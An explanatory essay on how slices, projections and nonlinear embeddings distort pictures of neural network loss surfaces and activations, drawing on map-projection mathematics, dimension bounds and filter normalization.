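# How misleading are two-dimensional pictures of neural network training and behavior?

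## Three ways to draw a high-dimensional object on a page

A neural network is a function whose output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the network does its task well. Researchers want to see this process and its results, but a page has two dimensions and the objects they study have thousands, millions or billions. So they draw contour maps of the quantity that training lowers, or scatter plots in which each dot stands for a long list of numbers. Nearly all of these pictures are made by cutting a slice, casting a shadow, or letting an algorithm arrange dots. Each method fails in a different way, so it helps to know which one produced a given picture.

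### A network with 13 parameters

A small network might use two inputs, a cart's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle, to decide whether the cart should brake. Each of its three hidden units multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. An output unit then combines the three results into a probability of braking. The hidden units have six weights and three constants in total, and the output unit has three weights and one constant, so the network has 13 adjustable numbers. These are its parameters, which researchers also loosely call its weights. Each setting of all 13 is one point in a 13-dimensional parameter space.

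The loss is a number that measures how badly the network predicts its data. Suppose someone has recorded many situations and marked each one 1 (the cart should have braked) or 0. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.99 both amount to "brake", but the second is closer to 1 and earns a lower loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it as an average over $m$ examples:

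$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_m(\theta)}{m}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $\ell_1(\theta)$ is the error on the first example, $\ell_2(\theta)$ is the error on the second, and so on. Each example is an input with its correct answer. Every point in parameter space has a loss, so the losses form a surface over that space. Training moves the network along a path on this surface, mostly downhill.

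For each input, the three hidden units produce three numbers, which together are the activation for that input. The activation is also a point, in a three-dimensional space separate from parameter space. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For the cart, the policy is the whole network, which takes speed and distance as inputs and outputs the probability of braking.

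Thirteen dimensions are already too many to draw. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25,557,032 parameters according to PyTorch's *resnet50* page, and large language models have billions.

### Slice, projection, embedding

To cut a slice, a researcher picks a center $\theta^*$, usually the trained network, and two directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, each a list of numbers as long as the parameter list. The picture is then a plot of

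$$f(\alpha, \beta) = L(\theta^* + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the coordinates on the page. To color the spot (0.3, −0.2), the researcher adds 0.3 of $\delta$ to the trained parameters, subtracts 0.2 of $\eta$, loads the resulting network and measures its loss. A 50-by-50 grid takes 2,500 such measurements. The directions may point toward other trained networks, or they may be random, often after filter normalization, a rescaling that matches them to the size of the network's own weights.

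A linear projection starts from a set of points, such as the activations for a thousand inputs, instead of a function. The researcher chooses two perpendicular directions and plots how far each point lies along them, discarding its position in every other direction.

A nonlinear embedding algorithm starts from some relation among the points, such as which are near each other, and moves dots around the page until they reproduce that relation as closely as possible, instead of projecting the points onto a plane. The most popular of these algorithms are t-SNE and UMAP. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) prefer to call most of these methods "non-parametric", because they compute the dots' positions without learning a formula that maps each point to its position.

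A coil of wire with three turns, a radius of 1 and a rise of 0.5 per turn shows the difference. We can treat it as a function in three dimensions that equals 1 on the wire and 0 everywhere else. A vertical plane through the axis meets the wire twice per turn, so the slice consists of six dots in two columns. Each dot is in the correct position, but the slice leaves out the wire between them and so doesn't show that they are all part of a single wire.

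If we put 300 evenly spaced beads on the wire and project them straight down the axis, all of them appear this time, but the three turns overlap to form one circle, so two beads a full turn apart land on the same spot.

Isomap is an older embedding method that is easy to follow by hand. It links each bead to its nearest neighbors, measures the distance between any two beads along the links, and arranges the dots so that distances on the page match. Adjacent beads are about 0.06 apart and the next turn is 0.5 away, so the links run only along the wire, and Isomap lays the coil out as a straight line about 18.9 units long. No beads overlap and none are missing. But a bead one full turn up, which is 0.5 away in space, is 6.3 away on the page, farther than a bead half a turn along, which is 2.0 away in space and 3.2 away on the page.

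### Principal component analysis

A coil casts a circular shadow when lit along its axis and a wavy one when lit from the side. A two-dimensional projection of a high-dimensional object also depends on the direction chosen. The usual way to choose it is principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from the early twentieth century. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find is from 1960 and shows shell measurements of 48 turtles.

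The method first centers the data by subtracting the average point from every point. It then finds the direction along which the centered points spread out most, in the sense of having the largest variance (average squared distance from the center). That direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until the dimensions run out. In practice a computer gets them all at once from the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The components are that matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and as *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) explains, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ belonging to each one gives the variance along it. To draw the picture, the researcher keeps the first two. Their explained variance is the share of the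 total spread that survives on the page:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n}$$

No other linear projection to two dimensions keeps more.

For the beads on the coil, the three variances are about 0.52, 0.50 and 0.17, so the explained variance is 86%. But PCA's view is only 13 or 14 degrees from looking straight down the axis, and beads one turn apart land 0.12 apart on a ring about 2 across. The missing 14% holds most of the height, which distinguishes the coil from a hoop.

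A picture that keeps little of the variance can still show real structure. De Bodt and colleagues ran PCA on 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 numbers, and on 3,450 human genomes. The first two components explained 6.6% of the variance for the text and 5.8% for the genomes. The text plot was a blur, but the genome plot put African, European, East Asian and South Asian ancestry at the ends of its axes, though some groups that overlapped there separated along the third component. For mouse brain cells, the first two components explained 49.1%, but the researchers had already reduced that data to 50 components, so the share of the original variance is smaller. Explained variance measures how much spread a picture keeps, not whether it keeps the part that matters to a particular claim.

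### Curvature and saddle points

Claims about loss surfaces are often about their shape near one point, and the simplest surface that can mislead is $L = x^2 - y^2$. At the origin, its slope is zero in every direction. The loss rises on both sides along the $x$ axis and falls on both sides along the $y$ axis. A point like this is called a saddle point because the surface around it is shaped like a riding saddle.

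The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which record how the slope changes as one moves. For this surface it is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues, 2 and −2, are the curvatures along the two axes. A positive curvature bends upward and a negative one downward. Along any other direction the curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and the weights are the squared cosines of the angles between that direction and the eigenvectors. On the diagonal $y = x$ the two cancel and the loss stays at zero. So three people who each cut a one-dimensional slice through the same point could report a minimum, a maximum and a flat line, and every value they plotted would be correct.

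With more parameters there are more curvatures to check. A point with zero slope and no zero curvatures is a minimum only if all of its curvatures are positive. If the signs were independent coin flips, about one such point in 8,192 would be a minimum in the 13-parameter network, and essentially none would be in ResNet-50, but real curvatures don't behave this way. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) drew on results about random functions. In those functions, the share of negative curvatures at zero-slope points grows with the loss, so almost all such points at high loss are saddles, and the minima are close to the lowest loss available. They found the same pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images. They also note that many saddles are surrounded by broad plateaus, which slow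 training so much that a saddle can be mistaken for a minimum.

A slice can create the same impression. Kirven (2019), in *What is a Loss Landscape?*, trained a network with 13 parameters and drew a two-dimensional slice of its loss. The plot had two low points, the trained network and a second one that looked like a local minimum, a point where every small change to the parameters raises the loss. When Kirven restarted training from the second point, the loss went down in a direction outside the slice.

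### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Many slices use random directions, and random directions behave strangely when there are many dimensions. On a flat page, two random arrows can meet at any angle. The cosine of the angle measures how far they line up: 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line, 0 if they are perpendicular. In two dimensions its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.64, and in three it is exactly one half. Goldstein and Studer (2016), in *PhaseMax*, derive the formula for $n$ dimensions and show that it is very close to

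$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

once $n$ is large. The reason is cancellation. An arrow of length 1 in $n$ dimensions has coordinates of size roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. To get the cosine, one multiplies the two arrows coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Each product has size about $1/n$ and a random sign, and $n$ such terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. (The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, turns a typical size into an average size.) Li and colleagues quote the formula as the expected cosine itself, which is a slip, since the signed average is zero, but nothing in their argument hangs on it.

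For 25 million dimensions the formula gives 0.00016, which corresponds to an angle within about a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular. Exceptions are rare enough to ignore. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the probability density of the angle $\theta$ is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{n-2}$. For a network the size of ResNet-50, the density at 89 degrees is roughly $10^{1690}$ times smaller than at 90 degrees.

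Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so they can serve as the axes of a slice without correction. A random direction is also nearly perpendicular to any particular direction of interest, such as the one in which training moved the network or the one in which the loss falls away from a saddle.

### What alignment researchers use the pictures for

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and it uses these pictures partly because nobody can work out a network's goals by reading its billions of parameters. Some researchers look for stages in training, hoping to notice when a new ability or habit forms. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* applies PCA to a small network's errors during training, and the resulting path turns just where the network suddenly begins to generalize. *Loss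 Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the local geometry of the loss instead, and most of the stages it finds coincide with changes in the network's internal structure and behavior. Others test whether safety training is stable. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, replaced $L$ in the slice formula with a safety score and found that four open language models kept refusing harmful requests under small random changes to their weights, then abruptly stopped under larger ones. Researchers also try to locate traits inside a model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had language models play 275 characters and ran PCA on the average activations for each. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among characters, depending on the model, but the same kind of components explained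 only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat replies.

Any of these pictures supports a claim only if it would look different were the claim false. Suppose the claim is that the coil is a single coiled wire. Six separate scraps of wire would give the same slice, a flat hoop would cast the same shadow down the axis, and a straight wire of the same length would give the same Isomap line, so none of the three pictures supports the claim by itself. The slice does rule out the hoop, which would have left two dots instead of six. For a real network, researchers can often build a null model, a process without the claimed structure, and plot it the same way for comparison. They can also test the claim without relying on a picture, as Kirven did by restarting training, and as Lu and colleagues did by pushing a model's activations along their axis and checking whether its behavior changed.

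## What every flat map must distort

Isomap could straighten the coil of wire because a wire bends without stretching. But half an orange peel tears at the rim when you press it onto a table, and Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1827 that no part of a globe's surface can be flattened without distorting some distances.

His result, the Theorema Egregium ("remarkable theorem"), is about the curvature of surfaces. At each point a surface has a direction in which it bends most and another in which it bends least, and its Gaussian curvature is the product of the two. A sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R^2$ everywhere and a flat sheet has curvature 0. So does a cylinder, which bends around its axis but not along it, and this is why the label of a tin can peels off flat. Measuring the bending seems to need a view from outside the surface. Gauss showed that surveyors who never leave the surface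 can work out the curvature from distances alone. One way is to walk a short distance $r$ from a point in every direction and measure the circumference $C$ of the resulting circle. The curvature is then

$$K = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{3\,(2\pi r - C)}{\pi r^3}$$

On flat ground, a circle of radius $r$ has circumference $C = 2\pi r$, so the curvature $K$ is 0. On a sphere of radius $R$, the circumference is slightly smaller, $C = 2\pi R \sin(r/R)$, and the formula gives $K = 1/R^2$.

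No flat map of a globe can keep every distance right. A surface's curvature can be calculated from distances measured along it, so a map that kept every distance would also have the globe's curvature. But a flat page has curvature 0, and a globe of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R^2$. Drawing the map to a smaller scale doesn't help, because it would then have to match a smaller globe, which is even more curved.

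The amount of distortion depends on how much of the globe the map covers. Every point on the equator is about 10,000 km from the North Pole, and the equator is about 40,000 km long. A flat circle with a radius of 10,000 km has a circumference of about 62,800 km, so a map that shows all distances from the pole correctly must stretch the equator by 57%. For a circle with a radius of 10 km, the mismatch is less than one part in two million, which is too small to matter on a town map.

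### Tissot's ellipses and Mercator's Greenland

In 1859 the French mathematician Nicolas Auguste Tissot described what a map does near a single point. A tiny circle on the globe becomes an ellipse on the map, now called Tissot's indicatrix. If the circle has radius 1, the ellipse's longer half-axis $a$ is the greatest stretch at that point and the shorter half-axis $b$ is the least. The map multiplies areas there by $ab$, and the largest error it makes in any angle, in the form given by *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026), is

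$$\omega = 2\arcsin\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The map preserves angles where $a = b$, because the circle stays a circle, and it preserves areas where $ab = 1$. A map that preserved both everywhere would have $a = b = 1$ everywhere, so it would also preserve all lengths, which Gauss proved impossible.

Gerardus Mercator's 1569 map preserves angles. It draws every circle of latitude as long as the equator, although the real circle at latitude $\varphi$ is only $\cos\varphi$ times as long. The map therefore stretches that circle east to west by a factor of $1/\cos\varphi$, and to preserve angles it must stretch north to south by the same factor. Areas grow by the square of this factor. At 60°, where the cosine is one half, lengths double and areas quadruple. At 72°, roughly the latitude of the middle of Greenland, lengths grow 3.2 times and areas about 10 times.

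Other maps can share Mercator's east–west stretch and make a different choice from north to south. At latitude 60° three of them compare as follows:

| Map | East–west stretch | North–south stretch | Area factor | Largest angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercator | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0° |
| Equirectangular (longitude and latitude as plain coordinates) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 39° |
| Cylindrical equal-area | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 74° |

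The equal-area map gets Greenland's size right by squashing it.

### Scoring a whole map

Some distortions appear only over long distances, so the ellipses don't show them. Goldberg and Gott (2008), in *Flexion and Skewness in Map Projections of the Earth*, imagine a truck driving straight ahead over the globe at constant speed while its image moves across the map. If the image turns, the map has bent a straight route, which they call flexion. If it speeds up or slows down, the map is lopsided, which they call skewness. On Mercator's map, the 49th parallel between the United States and Canada is a straight line, but a driver following it east would have to keep steering slightly left. The straight route on the globe between the ends of this stretch, in Washington State and Minnesota, lies entirely in Canada.

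They measured six errors: these two, errors in local shape, in area and in the distances between random pairs of points, and the length of any cut where the map splits the globe open. They divided each error by its value for the equirectangular map, squared the results and added them up. The equirectangular map therefore scores 6, and a perfect map would score 0. Without the penalty for cuts, someone could slice the globe into thinner and thinner petals, lay them out like a sunflower, and bring the local errors as close to zero as they liked.

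On Goldberg and Gott's distortion score, where lower is better, Mercator's map scores 8.308, and half of that comes from its distortion of area. The best map they ranked was the Winkel Tripel, which National Geographic uses, at 4.563. *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel* (Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei, 2021) reports a new single-sided map with a score of 4.497. The new map is better than the Winkel Tripel on shape and bending but worse on area, lopsidedness and distance, so slightly different weights would reverse the order. Goldberg and Gott call their weighting "certainly not unique".

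The other map in the 2021 paper is a disk with the northern hemisphere printed on one side and the southern on the other. To measure the distance between points on opposite sides, one runs a string over the edge. The map scores 0.881 and beats the Winkel Tripel on all six errors, so its advantage doesn't depend on how the errors are weighted. Its distances are at most 22.2% too long or too short. Distance errors on the Winkel Tripel have no limit, because two nearby boats on either side of the cut through the Pacific appear at opposite edges of the page.

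### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

A globe's surface is already two-dimensional. Away from the cuts and the poles, each place on the globe has its own point on a world map, and a known formula relates their positions. A reader who knows the factor $1/\cos\varphi$ can correct Greenland's size by hand.

Pictures of neural networks can't be corrected this way. From the picture alone, a reader can't separate two activations that a projection has put on the same spot, or recover the networks that a slice left out. A nonlinear embedding usually comes without a formula for undoing it.

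World maps also come with a published account of their errors. Plots of networks seldom do, though some researchers are trying to change this. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* draws Tissot's ellipses for networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a long vector. These networks are a convenient case because the true distances on the ground are known. The paper also cites similar displays for two-dimensional plots of data. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) argues that the usual quality scores for such plots, which compare points and their relationships, miss visible stretching and squeezing of the space between the dots. It proposes a score based on triangles drawn across the plot.

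The usual number for comparing maps with plots is the distortion, which *Inapproximability for metric embeddings into R^d* (Matoušek and Sidiropoulos, 2008) defines. Each pair of points has a ratio of distance on the page to true distance, and the distortion is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. A drawing to scale has distortion 1, whatever its scale. The double-sided disk has distortion $\pi/2$, about 1.57.

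### A thousand points at equal distances

Three points on a page can all be one unit apart, at the corners of a triangle. Adding a fourth point one unit from each of the others takes a third dimension, and in general $n$ points that are all one unit apart need $n - 1$ dimensions. How much must a flat drawing distort the distances between four or more such points?

Scale the drawing so that the two closest dots are one unit apart, and draw a disk of radius ½ around every dot. The disks can touch but not overlap, so together they cover an area of $n\pi/4$. Let $w$ be the distance between the two dots that are farthest apart. No two points in the disks are then more than $w + 1$ apart. Among all shapes with a given greatest width, the circle has the largest area, so the disks cover at most $\pi(w+1)^2/4$. Therefore

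$$\frac{n\pi}{4} \le \frac{\pi (w+1)^2}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \ge \sqrt{n} - 1$$

For 1,000 points, $w$ is at least 30.6. The farthest pair on the page is therefore at least about 30 times as far apart as the closest pair, even though the two pairs were originally the same distance apart. This holds for every drawing method. The bound is close to the best possible, because 1,000 dots arranged in a round honeycomb pattern, each one unit from its nearest neighbors, span about 33 units.

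The same argument with balls instead of disks gives $w \ge n^{1/k} - 1$ in $k$ dimensions, so the bound falls quickly as $k$ grows. For 1,000 points, it is 9 in three dimensions and just under 1 in ten, where it rules out nothing.

Distances are rarely exactly equal in practice, but in random high-dimensional data they are nearly equal. Random directions are almost perpendicular, so two random vectors of the same length are about $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart. In 768 dimensions, the number used for the Wikipedia paragraphs, this distance typically varies by only about 2%, so the bound barely changes. Real activations are not random, so a flat map may distort them less. The bound mostly describes how much the map will distort the noise in them.

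In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight mouse embryo cells whose members were all about equally far from one another in gene activity. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way when it reduced the data to two dimensions. Across two datasets, the ratio of largest to smallest distance within groups grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

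The limit of two dimensions can't explain all of that distortion. Seven equidistant points, for example, can be drawn at the corners and center of a regular hexagon, where the largest distance is only twice the smallest. The rest presumably comes from fitting each small group among thousands of other cells, and from using an algorithm that isn't designed to preserve distances. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) accept that such plots lose the distances but show that the plots can still keep useful information about neighborhoods and cell classes.

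Some sets of distances force more distortion than equidistant points do. Matoušek and Sidiropoulos consider any table of distances that obeys the triangle inequality, whether or not it comes from points in ordinary space. For some of these tables, every drawing in the plane has a distortion that grows in proportion to $n$, not $\sqrt{n}$. Matoušek and Sidiropoulos also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly $n^{1/34}$ of the smallest possible distortion.

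Another of their results matters more to someone checking a plot. If every group of five points in a set fits in the plane perfectly, the whole set does too. This test fails for fits that are only nearly perfect. In some sets, every small group of points fits almost exactly, but the whole set needs a large distortion, just as accurate town plans don't add up to an accurate flat map of the world. Spot checks on small groups therefore can't rule out large distortion in a plot.

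### How many dimensions are enough

If two dimensions are too few for most data, how many would do? The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, named after the two mathematicians who proved it, gives an answer that does not depend on how many dimensions the data started with. Choose an allowed error $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Any $n$ points can then move to $k$ dimensions, with every squared distance between them changing by a factor between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$, provided that

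$$k \ge \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

This version and its short proof come from *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2003). Projecting a pair of points from the original $d$ dimensions onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace shrinks their squared distance, on average, to $k/d$ of its original value. Multiplying all lengths by $\sqrt{d/k}$ corrects for this. The more dimensions one keeps, the more tightly the result clusters around the right value, and with $k$ as large as the formula requires, the chance that this pair is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/n^2$. Adding up the chances of failure for all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs gives at most $1 - 1/n$, so a single random projection has at least a $1/n$ chance of keeping every pair within $\varepsilon$. A good projection therefore exists, and repeated tries will find one.

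For 1,000 points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 5,921 dimensions. That $\varepsilon$ allows a 10% error in squared distances, which is about 5% in the distances themselves. Allowing a 10% error in the distances lowers the number to about 1,750.

Both numbers are larger than necessary, because a thousand points always lie in a flat space of 999 dimensions, where they keep all their distances exactly. Any $n$ points fit in $n - 1$ dimensions in this way, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives a smaller number only above about 7,700 points. For a million points it gives about 11,800 dimensions, even if each point is a list of 25 million parameters.

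The lemma shows that the number of dimensions given by the formula is enough. Particular data may need far fewer, and points that lie on a plane need only two. People sometimes misread the number as a minimum. Chari and Pachter, for example, write that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% "would require at least 1,842 dimensions".

Larsen and Nelson (2016) prove a lower bound in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*. For nearly the whole useful range of $\varepsilon$, some sets of $n$ points need a number of dimensions proportional to $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$, the same growth as in the lemma. This applies to every possible map, including nonlinear ones. The proof is a counting argument that starts with many perpendicular unit vectors and adds further points, each a little closer to a chosen subset of those vectors than to the others. Anyone with an accurate low-dimensional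 copy could recover all the subsets by measuring the distances in it. But a space with too few dimensions doesn't have enough distinguishable arrangements of points to represent every possible choice of subsets.

This left a small gap for very small errors. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, closed it with a construction found by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. For points in $d$ dimensions, the number needed in the worst case is proportional to

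$$\min\left\{d,\; n-1,\; \frac{\ln(2 + \varepsilon^2 n)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

and a linear map is enough to achieve it. The constant of proportionality is still unknown, so the result doesn't give an exact number of dimensions for 1,000 points. It does settle that, in the worst case, nonlinear methods can improve on linear ones by at most a constant factor if the goal is to keep all distances.

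Designers of nonlinear embeddings usually aim only to keep neighbors close and everything else farther away. Even this can be impossible on a page. Suppose a point has six neighbors, none of which are neighbors of each other. On the page, all six dots must lie within some radius $r$ of the central dot and more than $r$ from one another. Any two of them must then be more than 60° apart as seen from the center, so at most five can fit around it.

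Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove a general version. They treat the data as a graph, with a link between each pair of neighbors, and show that for the overwhelming majority of graphs, the number of dimensions needed to preserve these neighborhoods grows with $\log n$. Chains, rings and groups in which all points are neighbors are exceptions that need few dimensions. The result is limited evidence against real plots, because most possible graphs link each point to about half the others at random, and data rarely look like that. The paper also covers graphs in which each point has only a few neighbors, which are closer to what embedding algorithms work with. The number of dimensions needed for these typically still grows, though a little more slowly. Other mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show clusters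 that are well separated in the data.

### When two dimensions are enough

Two dimensions are enough for distances when the data lie on a plane or close to one. Any three points do, so a single flat slice can pass through any three trained networks and show all the distances between them correctly. For larger sets it depends on how far the points stray from the plane. If every point is within a height $h$ of it, a pair whose true distance is $s$ appears on the page at a distance between

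$$\sqrt{s^2 - 4h^2} \quad \text{and} \quad s$$

as long as $s$ is at least $2h$. A pair $10h$ apart comes out at most 2% too close. A pair $2h$ apart can land on the same spot. So a projection can get the overall layout right and still be useless for deciding which points are nearest neighbors.

For PCA, explained variance gives a rough check. It equals the share of the squared distances, added up over all pairs, that survives on the page. The plot of Wikipedia paragraphs lost 93.4% of that total. For 1,000 equidistant points the share is 2/999, or 0.2%, and every plane through their 999-dimensional space does equally well. PCA then has no basis for preferring one plane to another, so its choice is in effect random, and as Chari and Pachter point out, the result can contain apparent structure and outliers that are not in the data. (A person free to choose the plane can do worse, and pick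 one that shows a pattern they were hoping for.)

Projecting points onto a random plane is a poor substitute for using a well-chosen one. If the points come from a high-dimensional space, then after rescaling to correct the average squared distance, only about 7% of pairs keep their squared distance to within 10%, and about one pair in ten shrinks to less than a third of its true distance.

Data can also lie on a curved sheet. A sheet curved like a rolled-up poster has zero Gaussian curvature, and a method such as Isomap can in principle unroll it and preserve all distances along the sheet. If the sheet is curved like a sphere, Gauss's theorem applies again, and a flat map can be nearly accurate only for small patches.

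## Loss surfaces drawn along random directions

A slice through a loss surface isn't distorted the way a world map is, but whoever draws it has to choose its directions and scale, and readers have to guess what lies outside it. The directions are usually random, and people look at whether the loss around the trained network forms a smooth bowl or rough terrain, and at how wide the bowl is.

The width matters because of an old conjecture that networks in wider valleys generalize better, meaning they do better on data they didn't train on. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. If the difference is a small sideways shift, a network in a wide, flat valley will still have a low loss, but a network at the bottom of a narrow crack may not. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed a version of this idea in 1997, and later experiments found that flatter minima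 did tend to generalize better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) accepted those findings but showed that the usual measures of flatness can give almost any value for the same network.

### One network at two sharpnesses

The argument uses ReLU, a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input to a ReLU becomes 10 times larger, so does the output. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing the weights in the next layer by 10 therefore leaves the network's output exactly the same for every input.

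The smallest example has one hidden unit and two weights, $a$ and $b$, and turns an input $x$ into $b \cdot \max(ax, 0)$. Suppose that the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1. With squared error and a positive $a$, the loss is

$$L(a, b) = (ab - 1)^2$$

The loss is zero wherever $ab = 1$, for example at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), where the two networks give the same output for every input. Adding 0.1 to $b$ raises the first network's output from 1 to 1.1 and its loss from 0 to 0.01, but it raises the second network's output from 1 to 2 and its loss from 0 to 1. Plots with the same axis range would show a gentle valley around the first minimum and a steep one around the second. The largest curvature at each minimum is $2(a^2 + b^2)$, which is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second.

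In a full-sized network, multiplying one layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the next by $\alpha$ divides the curvatures within the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those within the next by $\alpha^2$. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent, and in deep networks this rescaling can make many curvatures large at once. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because that volume is always infinite for these networks. In the example, the region is a strip along the curve $ab = 1$ that narrows too slowly as $a$ grows for its area to be finite.

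Since $ab = 1$, rescaling the weights can raise the curvature $2(a^2 + b^2)$ without limit but can't lower it below 4, its value when the two weights are equal. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) points out that, in two-layer networks generally, rescaling can make a flat solution look sharp but can't make a sharp solution arbitrarily flat.

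Ordinary training also changes the scale of the weights. Li and colleagues trained two VGG-9 networks, which are nine-layer image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They updated one network's weights after each batch of 128 images and the other's after each batch of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the straight line between the two trained networks. The small-batch network sat in a wide valley and the large-batch network in a narrow one. The small-batch network also had the lower test error, as the conjecture would predict.

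Then they turned on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. The large-batch network now looked much flatter than the small-batch one, but the small-batch network still had the lower test error.

The sizes of the weights explain the reversal. One pass through the 50,000 training images takes about 390 updates with batches of 128 but only six or seven with batches of 8,192, so weight decay shrank the small-batch weights far more often. Without weight decay, the small-batch weights had grown larger than the large-batch weights. VGG-9 also uses batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, so the overall size of its weights hardly affects what it computes. It does affect the plot, because adding 0.1 to a weight of 0.2 is a much larger change than adding 0.1 to a weight of 5.

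### Filter normalization

Li and colleagues' remedy is to measure each step relative to the weights it changes. It works on one filter at a time. In an image network, a filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the image to detect one pattern. In an ordinary layer, it is the set of weights leading into one unit. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ with one number from a bell curve for every parameter of the network $\theta$.
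2. For filter $j$ of layer $i$, compute the length of the random block $d_{i,j}$ and the length of the network's own block $\theta_{i,j}$. The length is the square root of the sum of squares.
3. Rescale the random block to the network's length:

$$d_{i,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}\, \lVert \theta_{i,j} \rVert$$

4. Set the entries for batch normalization's own parameters to zero, so that they stay fixed.
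5. Make a second direction the same way, and plot the loss on the plane through the trained network.

A step of 1 along such a direction moves each filter by a distance equal to that filter's length. In the two-weight example, the direction for the network at (10, 0.1) has entries of size 10 and 0.1, and the direction for the network at (1, 1) has two entries of size 1. If the entries have the same signs in both directions, the two plots are identical, as they should be for networks that compute the same function.

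When Li and colleagues redrew the VGG-9 plots this way, most of the difference between the two networks disappeared. The large-batch minima still looked somewhat sharper, which agreed with their higher test errors. When they rescaled whole layers instead of filters, they found a case where the flatter-looking network had the higher test error.

Filter normalization cancels a rescaling of whole layers, but ReLU networks also allow a rescaling of single units. Suppose a unit takes input from two hidden units with weights 3 and 4. Multiplying everything leading into the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the weights to 0.3 and 4 but leaves the network's behavior the same. A filter-normalized direction spreads its change about equally over both weights, so it typically changes the weight of 0.3 by nearly 3. That weight now multiplies a signal 10 times stronger,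 so the plotted effect of changing it is about eight times larger than before the rescaling. Scaling each weight's change to the size of that weight would fix this.

A reviewer of Li and colleagues' conference paper pointed out another limit: exact rescaling works for ReLU but not for nonlinear functions in general. Modern language models mostly use other functions, but they still have related symmetries. For example, in a transformer's attention layers, doubling one matrix and halving the matrix paired with it leaves the output unchanged.

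Even when a change to the weights is scaled to match their size, it can change the network's output far more. In a plain 20-layer network, a step of 1 along a filter-normalized direction adds a random change to each filter. This change is as long as the filter and nearly perpendicular to it, so the filter becomes about $\sqrt{2}$ times longer. If every layer's output grows in proportion, the final output grows about a thousandfold.

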